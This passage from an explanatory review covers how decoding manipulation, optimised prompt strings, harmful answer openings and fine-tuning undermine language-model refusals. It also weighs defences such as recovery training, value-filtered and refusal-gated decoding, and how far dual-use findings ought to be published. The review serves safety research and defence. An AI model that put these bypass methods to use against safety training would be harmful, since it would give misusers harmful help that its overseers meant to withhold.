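| Optimised string added to the prompt, main collection | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same attack, second collection | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, main collection | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, another collection | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Attack success fell most on one of the two collections tested with varied decoding settings. Harmful beginnings, which the training had covered, also rarely worked any more, though the test used only lengths within the training range. The optimised strings still worked on nearly a fifth of the instructions. Tests by Lyu and colleagues showed that harmful passages in the middle of a refusal also remain a weakness.

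The repair made Llama slightly less helpful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the original Llama won 51.8% of the time and the repaired version won 49.5%.

Recovery training can reduce risk even if nobody forces a bad beginning. The novel chatbot opens with a plot summary in 0.1% of responses and reveals the ending in 90% of those, so its query risk is 0.09%. If recovery training cuts the 90% to 5%, the query risk falls to 0.005%, even if plot summaries remain just as frequent. RePULSe would probably reduce the 0.1% instead. The two methods could complement each other, although neither study combined them.

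Later training can weaken any such repair, even when the new task is harmless. Qi and colleagues trained the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalised changes to the first few tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1 compared with 51.7). The recovery-trained model also lost less safety than the original when trained on harmless tasks.

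### Blocking risky tokens

Changing the decoding avoids retraining the language model, and it can use the value estimates from guided probing. Einbinder and colleagues call their method value-filtered decoding. At each step, it discards every token whose safety value is below a threshold $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$q(v)=\begin{cases}P(v)/Z_c & \text{if the safety value after }v\text{ is at least }c,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

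Here $P(v)$ is the token's original probability and $Z_c$ is the total probability of the tokens that remain. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original, $\ln(1/Z_c)$, of any that gives the discarded tokens zero probability. Discarding tokens that hold 2% of the probability gives a divergence of about 0.02 nats.

The table compares the filter with steering away from harm at $\lambda=-5$ for the choice among tokens A, B and C in the novel example.

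| | Safety value | Original | Filter, c = 0.5 | Steering, λ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.948 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Risk if only this token changes | | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| KL divergence from the original | | 0 | 0.020 nats | 0.023 nats |

Steering reduces the risk a little more, as expected, because its formula minimises risk for a given KL divergence. But it also cuts B's probability by more than a third, even though nine in ten answers that follow B are harmless. The filter removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B the same. It changes nothing at a step where every token is above the threshold.

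Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact safety values, filtering never makes an answer less safe on average. In fact, a filter with exact values and any positive threshold would block every harmful answer, because a completed harmful answer has a safety value of 0 and the filter would reject its last token. Another token would always be available, because the safety value of a prefix is the average over its possible next tokens, so at least one of them is no less safe than the prefix. The threshold would determine only how early the filter intervenes. A real filter lets harmful answers through because its estimates of these values are wrong.

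### How often does the filter disturb a safe answer?

Some answers look risky halfway through and end harmlessly. A chatbot might begin to describe the last chapter, then say only that it is beautifully written. If the safety value dips below $c$ on the way, the filter changes an answer that needed no change. With exact values, the chance of this happening to a safe answer is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right],$$

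where $p$ is the probability that the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely and the average is over the prompts that produced safe answers. If $c=0.2$ and $p=0.95$ for every prompt, the limit is 1.3%.

The proof tracks the odds of harm as the model writes its answer. At $p=0.95$, the odds start at 1 to 19. For the safety value to fall below 0.2, they must rise above 4 to 1, a 76-fold increase. Among answers that end safely, the ratio of the current odds to the starting odds behaves like winnings in a fair game, so its average stays at 1. Because the ratio is never negative, it can be as high as 76 at any given moment in at most 1 in 76 of these answers. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the whole answer, so at most 1.3% of answers that end safely ever have a safety value below 0.2.

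The average in the formula simplifies to the overall share of harmful answers divided by the overall share of safe ones. This is because each prompt is weighted by how often it produces safe answers, $p$, which cancels the $p$ in the denominator. If 16% of a model's answers are harmful, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 0.25 × 0.16/0.84, or 4.8%, of the safe ones.

That figure is for the whole collection of prompts, and the limit for an individual prompt can be much higher. For a prompt with $p=0.1$, the same threshold gives a limit of 225%, which is too high to rule anything out.

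### Calibrating the threshold

The guarantee depends on exact values, but Einbinder and colleagues found large errors in their estimates when they compared predicted probabilities of safety with how often answers were safe. On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average gap was between 0.13 and 0.16, depending on the part of the answer. About 16% of the unfiltered answers in that collection were harmful, so the average gap was nearly as large as the rate of harm. On two other collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, the average gap was between 0.16 and 0.20.

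The estimator was much better at ranking answers. Given one safe and one unsafe answer from HH-RLHF, it scored the safe one higher about 95% of the time. So it can still pick out the riskier tokens, but a threshold of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of safety.

The researchers therefore set the threshold from data. They let the unfiltered model answer a fresh set of prompts, kept the safe answers, and recorded the lowest estimated safety value each one reached. They then set the threshold as high as possible while letting no more than a given share of these values fall below it. With 999 safe answers and a 5% target, for example, the method allows 49 to fall below, slightly under 5%, to account for the limited sample.

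This procedure, known as conformal risk control, keeps the average rate of unnecessary interventions within the target no matter how bad the estimator is. A poor estimator gives low scores to many safe answers, which forces the threshold down until the filter blocks very little. In tests, the rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the target. The guarantee assumes that future safe answers resemble those in the calibration set, and it would no longer apply if, for example, attackers began sending very different prompts. It also doesn't cover how many harmful answers the filter stops.

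### How much safer are the filtered answers?

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with Controlled Decoding, a steering method from Mudgal and colleagues, using the same value estimator for both. They then repeated the test with random noise added to the estimates at every step, up to twice the estimates' normal variation. The first column gives the share of safe answers that the filter was allowed to disturb, and the others give the share of answers that the judge rated harmless.

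| Collection | Allowed disturbance | No filter | Filter | Controlled Decoding | Filter, most noise | Controlled Decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.870 |

These results are less impressive given how many already safe answers the filter was allowed to change. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where its lead is largest, the limit was 85%, and the researchers advise against setting it that high. With a 5% limit on HH-RLHF, the filtered answers were no safer than the unfiltered ones. With a 25% limit, 89.5% to 91.5% of the answers were harmless. On BeaverTails, there was little or no gain even at 25%.

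The comparison also uses Controlled Decoding at $\lambda=0.2$, the weakest of the five strengths the researchers tried elsewhere. They chose it so that both methods met a similar safety requirement, but a stronger setting might have narrowed the gap. On HH-RLHF, the gap is three percentage points and each figure has a standard error of about two, so the gap could be due to chance. The judge had also labelled the training data for the value estimator, which favours both methods over no filter.

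With noise included, the filter did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. An error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, while every error affects steering. In the novel example, the estimator can be wrong by almost 0.1 in either direction without changing which tokens a threshold of 0.5 removes. The filter does worse when many tokens are close to the threshold. At $c=0.85$, underestimating B by 0.06 would remove it and shift about 8% of the probability. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the noise lowered the share of harmless answers to as little as 0.85.

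The filter left many answers unchanged, word for word, whereas the steering methods changed every answer. This advantage does not depend on the judge. At a given level of safety, filtered answers were about as helpful as steered ones. The filter was also about as fast as the steering methods, apart from a slight slowdown at the strictest settings. However, Einbinder and colleagues show several cases in which it replaced a token in a safe answer and the new answer was unsafe.

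### Keeping a refusal the model would already give

Howard and colleagues aim more narrowly to stop high temperatures from weakening refusals. Their refusal-gated decoding starts writing a greedy answer and compares it with a list of known refusal openings. If the answer still matches when it ends, the user gets that refusal. As soon as it stops matching, the program discards the text and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature. The method uses no value estimator and relies on refusals being uniform and recognisable within a few tokens.

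At a temperature of 2, an average of 98.3% of greedy refusals survived with the gate, compared with 91.9% without it. The lowest share without the gate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on a collection of disguised harmful and harmless requests, and the gate raised it to 96.1%. In the harder test of ten answers per prompt, the gate reduced the share of refused prompts with at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. That share had earlier ranged from 14.5% to 38.2%, and with the gate it ranged from 1.5% to 11.9%.

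Most of the remaining losses came from refusals from greedy decoding whose wording was not on the list. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate missed a fifth of the refusals, but the high-temperature sample was still a refusal for most of those prompts.

The program adds little time because it reuses its processing of the prompt and usually abandons the greedy answer early. For prompts that the model does not refuse, the median response took 2.2% to 4.3% longer. Writing a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the response time. A second version predicts from the model's hidden states whether the model will refuse, often without writing anything, and adds at most 0.5%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the model would not refuse went on to ordinary sampling, so creative or varied answers were almost unaffected.

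The gate adds no protection if the greedy answer is harmful, and it preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests along with justified ones. Value-filtered decoding can in principle catch harm at any point in an answer, even if the answer didn't begin as a refusal, but it needs an estimator that is accurate across a much wider range of cases.

### Borrowing safety from another model

A decoding defence can also take its guidance from a safer model. SafeDecoding, published in 2024, trains a safer copy of the original and combines the two models' probabilities for the first few tokens of each answer. It considers only tokens that rank high in both models and gives each one a score of

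$$P(v)+\alpha\big(P'(v)-P(v)\big),$$

where $P'$ is the safer copy's probability and $\alpha$ sets its influence. The scores are then rescaled into probabilities. If the original chatbot gives a plot summary a probability of 0.60 and the safer copy gives it 0.10, $\alpha=0.5$ results in a score of 0.35.

Correcting only the opening of a response leaves a model exposed if harm begins later, and the safer copy is as large as the original. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) replaces that copy with a much smaller model that has gone through recovery training. A 1.1-billion-parameter model can help protect a 13-billion-parameter one if both use the same vocabulary.

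Simply putting the small model into SafeDecoding did not work. Giving it enough influence to make the large model recover from harmful beginnings also made the large model much worse at school mathematics, while reducing that influence left too little protection.

Wang and colleagues' solution varies the small model's role according to how well the two models agree. The small model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them all at once, and the program counts how many pass. On a harmless request, both models tend to answer and most drafts pass. The program then favours tokens that both models rank highly, and falls back on the large model when that model's top choices are missing from the small model's list. If a jailbreak works on the large model, the small one still tends to refuse, so few drafts pass. The program then accepts the top tokens of either model, which allows a refusal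 even when the large model gave it a very low probability.

Drafting also saves time because the large model can check several tokens together faster than it can write them one by one. Wang and colleagues report that the combination was faster than the large model alone, stayed helpful on harmless requests and became able to recover from harmful beginnings. For Vicuna, a model with weak safety training, the combination was safer than fine-tuning the model directly. But how much the models agree is only an indirect sign of danger. They could also disagree on a difficult but harmless problem because the small model cannot solve it.

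| Defence | What it protects | Effect on speed | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-filtered decoding | Any part of an answer, if the estimate is right | Similar to other steering methods | Changes a chosen share of safe answers |
| Refusal-gated decoding | Refusals that the model gives under greedy decoding | 2.2% to 4.3% slower | Leaves at least 98.1% of non-refusals to ordinary sampling |
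| SafeDecoding | The first few tokens | Runs a second model of similar size for those tokens | Can change how any answer begins |
| Speculative safety-aware decoding | Recovery after a harmful beginning | Faster than the large model alone | Stays helpful, according to its developers |

### Who controls the decoding?

All four of these defences are programs that run alongside the model, so a company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply them to every answer. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and use ordinary decoding instead. Qi and colleagues point out that attackers can easily control how an open model generates text. Refusal-gated decoding is an especially clear case, since someone who raises the temperature to weaken refusals can just as easily leave out the gate.

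Repairs made by training are part of the weights, so they remain whatever program generates the text. Recovery training reduced harmful answers even when the testers varied the decoding settings. But people who have the weights can retrain the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Llama on harmful examples, its safety still broke down, although in several cases it gave fewer harmful answers than the original model after the same fine-tuning.

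## Who could misuse these methods, and what should be published?

Anyone who has a model's weights can steer its decoding, because the program that picks each token runs on their own computer. They can read and change the probability of every token, write part of the answer themselves, inspect the model's hidden states and leave out any defences built into the decoding. They need hardware, some programming skill and a scorer, but they don't need anyone's permission, and no provider sees their requests.

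People who use a model through a company's service have much less control, because the service runs the decoding and returns the text, sometimes with a few numbers. Those numbers largely determine how much these users could do with guided decoding.

### What hosted services reveal

Some services return log probabilities for the chosen token and its most likely alternatives. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an agreeing opening ranked eleventh among LLaMA-2's candidate tokens, so a list of 20 tokens would have included it but a list of ten would not. To steer the model towards a token it did not choose, the user must also be able to make it continue from that token. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a commercial model using the token probabilities that its service exposed, so keeping the weights private does not rule out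 such attempts.

The newest hosted models mostly reveal less. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September as its most capable model, supports neither log probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, states the general rule that requests must leave out all of these settings unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that level, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so users of those three can apparently still get log probabilities when the model answers without reasoning first. The guide presents this as a compatibility rule, not as a safeguard.

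Measurements made with reasoning off may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with reasoning on. One of the small models that Chen and colleagues tested failed far more often when it reasoned, so a tester who could see probabilities only with reasoning off would have missed nearly all of the problem.

Anthropic has an interface for programs originally written for OpenAI's models. In September 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* listed requests for log probabilities as "ignored" but allowed users to set top-p and any temperature up to 1. A more recent Chinese version, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, still lists log probabilities as ignored. It adds that for Claude 4.7 and later models, any temperature below 1, or any top-p other than 0.99, produces an error. Temperatures above 1 count as 1, so everyone who uses these models through the interface gets the same decoding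 settings. This makes a safety test easier to interpret, because a failure rate measured at those settings applies to all of these users.

Google's position is harder to establish. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* reference page still offered them as an option in March 2026, without listing the models that support them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum from the spring of 2026, a customer quotes an error message stating that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature. By August another customer had reported the same problem with 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. These reports come from customers, not Google, and they conflict on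 whether the older 2.5 models still return log probabilities.

A user who can't see log probabilities can still ask the same question thousands of times. GPT-6 Sol cost $10 per million output tokens at launch, so 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would cost about $20, not counting the prompts or any reasoning. Repeating this for all 313 queries used by Angell and colleagues would cost about $6,300. But the provider would receive more than three million requests for harmful help and could close the account long before the user finished.

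Hiding log probabilities also hinders honest outside testers. Importance sampling requires the tested model's probability for text that a different model wrote, but the option on Google's reference page covers only the tokens that the model itself produces. Unless the developer grants deeper access, an outside tester of a closed model has to sample many responses from it directly and count the failures.

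### Five things that a study can release

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research products developed without harmful intent. The definition excludes work whose primary use is harmful. A program built to find harmful answers so that a model can be repaired therefore falls under the definition if attackers reuse it, while a scorer built to sell to attackers does not, even though the two could contain the same code.

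A study of guided decoding can produce at least five things, and they differ greatly in how much they help defenders and misusers. Arguments about publication often treat the study as a single object.

| What the researchers release | What a defender gains | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| A risk estimate | A way to rank repairs and check whether they worked | An idea of which models or topics are weakest |
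| A description of a weakness | A reason to test other models and design a repair | A hint about where to push |
| A scorer | A filter for answers or for risky tokens | A guide towards harmful answers |
| Search code | A way to repeat the test on a repaired model | Less work to do, if they have access to a suitable model |
| A collection of harmful answers | Examples for training models and checking judges | Text to use directly, without any model |

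Risk estimates are the safest of these to publish, if they are not too specific. If a prompt has a query risk of $\rho$, a person needs $1/\rho$ attempts on average to get a harmful answer. Suppose the obvious wording of a request has a risk of $10^{-4}$ and one rewording has a risk of $10^{-2}$. Publishing the rewording would save a misuser about 9,900 attempts on average. Reporting only that the risk varies a hundredfold between wordings is almost as useful to the developer, and a misuser would still have to find the rewording.

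Scorers are harder to classify because the same one can steer a model toward safer or less safe responses. Withholding a scorer also gives limited protection if, as Qian and colleagues claim, people can recover a safety reward from a safety-trained model itself. Researchers already share many scorers for good reasons. For example, Wachi and colleagues tested a protective system with a reward model that Dai and colleagues had trained and shared.

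A collection of harmful answers has the worst balance of benefit and risk. Readers can use it without hardware, skill or access to a model, and Wang and colleagues warn that the answers such a search discovers can help later attacks. The developer of the tested model gains little from publication, because researchers can privately send it the prompts, settings and model version it needs to regenerate the answers. A repair doesn't necessarily need a large collection either. Qi and colleagues used 256 examples to teach Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings.

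People who study judges need the text of the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that most of the flagged answers in its sample were harmless, a finding that required people to read 6,642 of them. That is a good reason to share such collections with other researchers, but not to put them on a public website.

### The case for publishing

Advocates of publication point out that the weakness exists whether or not anyone describes it. A developer cannot repair a fault it does not know about, and a fault in one model is often present in others. Researchers also cannot privately notify many of the people who need to know, because thousands of companies and hobbyists may be running an open model they downloaded years ago. Publication reaches them and lets other researchers find mistakes in the original work.

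Research on shallow safety alignment gives this argument some support. Huang and colleagues showed that unusual decoding settings could break refusals. Qi and colleagues then tested their recovery training against such settings, and Lyu and colleagues later found where that kind of training still fell short. Each later group could build on the previous group's work because that group had described the weakness publicly.

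Researchers tested these repairs in papers, though, and that does not show that any company adopted them. It is also unclear how much of the progress required publishing more than a description and some measurements. Someone who had read only that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens could have thought of recovery training without seeing any harmful answers.

Waiting for a repair before publishing a weakness does less good for an open model than for a hosted one. When a company fixes a hosted model, every user gets the fix at once. The company can also publish new weights for an open model, but people who downloaded the old ones still have them, and the weakness can still be exploited in those copies.

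### The case for restricting

The best argument for restricting publication is that it makes misuse harder. Building a scorer and a search program takes expertise and time, and most people who want harmful help have neither. If researchers publish working tools, these people no longer need to build their own, and they don't even need to run a search if the answers are published too. Publication is also irreversible, since nobody can recall a file that others have copied, while researchers who start cautiously can release more later.

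Research can be restricted without being banned. Kaffee and colleagues summarise the objections to bans that Marchant and Pope set out in 2009. No country can enforce a ban on a field of research everywhere, and international agreements are rare. Laws written for a fast-moving field soon become imprecise or obsolete, and interest groups can abuse them. It is also hard to predict which results will be dangerous. Marchant and Pope preferred laws against misuse, or limits on publication that the research community sets for itself.

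Limiting access can also shut out legitimate users, as Kaffee and colleagues note. Requests from students, small companies and researchers in countries without a well-known laboratory can be ignored along with those from people who misuse models. If only the developer and its chosen partners can run a test, nobody independent can check a claim that the model passed it.

The most useful evidence for deciding between the two sides would show how many people tried to cause harm with a published tool, how many succeeded, and how many of those would have succeeded without it. Attack studies do not provide this, because they measure what a model writes in a test, not what people do with it. Their success rates may also exaggerate how useful the output would be to a misuser, because judges sometimes flag harmless responses and some studies count instructions that would not work.

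### What does a release add?

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. If $N$ people want to misuse a model, and the share who succeed is $p_0$ without the release and $p_1$ with it, then the number of extra successes is

$$N(p_1-p_0).$$

Suppose 1,000 people want to learn how a novel ends from a chatbot that must not reveal it. The chatbot's weights are public, and 300 of them know how to retrain it to reveal the ending. Publishing a guided search program helps another 20, who can run a program but cannot retrain a model, so its marginal risk is 20 successes. Publishing a list of the chatbot's spoilers helps all 700 who cannot retrain it. The list therefore adds 35 times as much risk as the program, even though both come from the same study.

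People with access to a model's open weights have powerful alternatives to guided decoding. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a few harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to most requests. When Wang and colleagues used guided decoding on the same model, its rate of harmful answers stayed below half. The two studies used different questions and judges, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a capable misuser with the weights would have had little reason to choose guided decoding.

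Defenders cannot substitute retraining for guided search as easily as misusers can, because they want to know how the original model behaves and retraining produces a different one. They could still use the retrained copy as a proposal model for importance sampling. Guided search on an open model therefore seems to give defenders something new while adding fairly little for misusers. This is the best reason to publish search code for models whose weights are already public.

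The argument is much weaker for hosted models. Their users can't retrain the weights at will, so the baseline $p_0$ may be low, and a method that works through a service's log probabilities could add a lot of risk. The argument also doesn't cover collections of answers, because someone who can only read them isn't helped by a few experts being able to retrain a model. It may also stop holding over time. Kaffee and colleagues mention work by Henderson and others on building models that resist being adapted to harmful tasks. If developers made retraining hard, guided decoding would become one of the easier routes left, and its marginal risk would rise even if the method stayed the same.

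Judging each release separately can also hide how small risks add up. If each of ten releases lets 20 more people in 1,000 succeed, each increase looks negligible compared with what is already public, but together they add 200. Anyone who judges a release by its marginal risk should therefore also compare the current level of risk with the level a few years earlier.

This evidence gives researchers good reason to publish aggregate risk estimates and general descriptions of weaknesses, but little reason to publish harmful answers. They need to decide case by case whether to release scorers and code, based mainly on whether the tested model's weights are public, whether similar tools already exist, and whether people could use the release without further skill.

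### Who checks before publication?

Much of this currently depends on individual researchers. In a spring 2022 survey of people working on language technology by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Of those asked how they prevented misuse of their work, 31.8% said they took no steps. Another 22.7% chose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, which isn't an option for researchers whose task is to find harmful answers. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support.

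The survey closed before ChatGPT appeared, and only 48 of the 256 people who started it finished, nearly all of them in Europe or North America. People concerned about misuse were probably more likely to finish, so the field as a whole may have been less careful than the survey's results suggest.

University ethics boards may not address misuse, because they usually focus on protecting the people who take part in a study. In a guided decoding experiment, the only participants may be the annotators who read the answers. The board might ask whether reading them is distressing, but not what happens to the files afterwards. Kaffee and colleagues describe one alternative, an Ethics and Society Review proposed by Bernstein and others, which examines a project's wider effects at the proposal stage. A trial found that the review influenced the proposals. Review at this stage is useful for research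 on harmful answers because the team can still decide to store counts instead of text.

Kaffee and colleagues also offer a checklist of eight questions for authors. One is whether they stated the intended use of what they created. Four are about whether others could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three cover institutional resources, ethics training and approval by an ethics board. Authors would answer "yes" to the harm and manipulation questions for almost any harm-seeking scorer and the answers it finds, so the checklist can help start a discussion but isn't enough to decide what to release. It would be more useful if authors completed it separately for the estimate, the description, the scorer, the code and the answers the scorer finds.

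### From private report to public release

A sensible first step after finding a serious weakness is to tell the developer privately. The report should include everything that can change the result: the model version, prompt format, decoding settings, judge and number of answers sampled. Without these details, a developer might run the same prompts at its default settings, see only refusals and conclude that nothing is wrong. If the weakness probably affects several companies' models, each company needs the report. A fixed publication date gives companies time to act without letting them postpone publication indefinitely.

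Researchers can release their material in stages. They might first publish the aggregate estimates and a general description, then give the scorer and code to approved testers, and decide about wider release once the developer has responded. Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next, such as a successful retest or an independent review. Otherwise they either release everything after an arbitrary delay or never get past the first stage.

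AI companies already control access to other sensitive tools. In August 2026, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity defenders into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models for work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and provides models trained for security work, which users may apply only to systems they have permission to test. OpenAI also restricts access to a harm classifier that helps approved organisations sort possible images of child sexual abuse for human review. A similar arrangement could work for cost models and collections of harmful answers.

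The owner of a scorer could also run it as a service and keep the weights private. Judging 1,000 finished answers takes 1,000 scores. Using the scorer to steer a single 200-token answer, with 20 candidates at each step, takes 4,000 scores, nearly all of them for fragments that differ by one token. To make steering harder, the owner could refuse fragments or limit how many each user may submit, and could return a verdict instead of a precise number. These limits would also hinder researchers who want to build a token filter, so those researchers would need a separate agreement.

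A developer that controls all access to its model can reject applicants who criticize it, or approve only testers who promise not to publish. An independent institute with published criteria would be less tempted to do this, though it would need enough staff to decide quickly.

### Protection for testers

A researcher who asks a hosted model for thousands of harmful answers looks much like an attacker to the model's provider. The provider may close the researcher's account, and may threaten legal action if the testing broke the terms of use. Researchers who fear this will tend to test open models instead or keep their findings private, so the provider learns less about the model its customers use.

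A safe harbour is a written promise not to penalise people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. The rules could require testers to register their accounts, collect no more harmful text than they need, store it securely and report serious findings privately before publishing. The rules would have to allow repeated sampling, because a tester who must stop after the first harmful answer cannot estimate how probable such an answer is.

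A provider's promise not to sue testers covers only its own claims. It does not bind other companies or people named in a harmful answer, and it does not make possessing illegal material lawful. Testers whose prompts might produce such material therefore need legal advice before they start, even if they run an open model on their own computer and have no provider account to lose.
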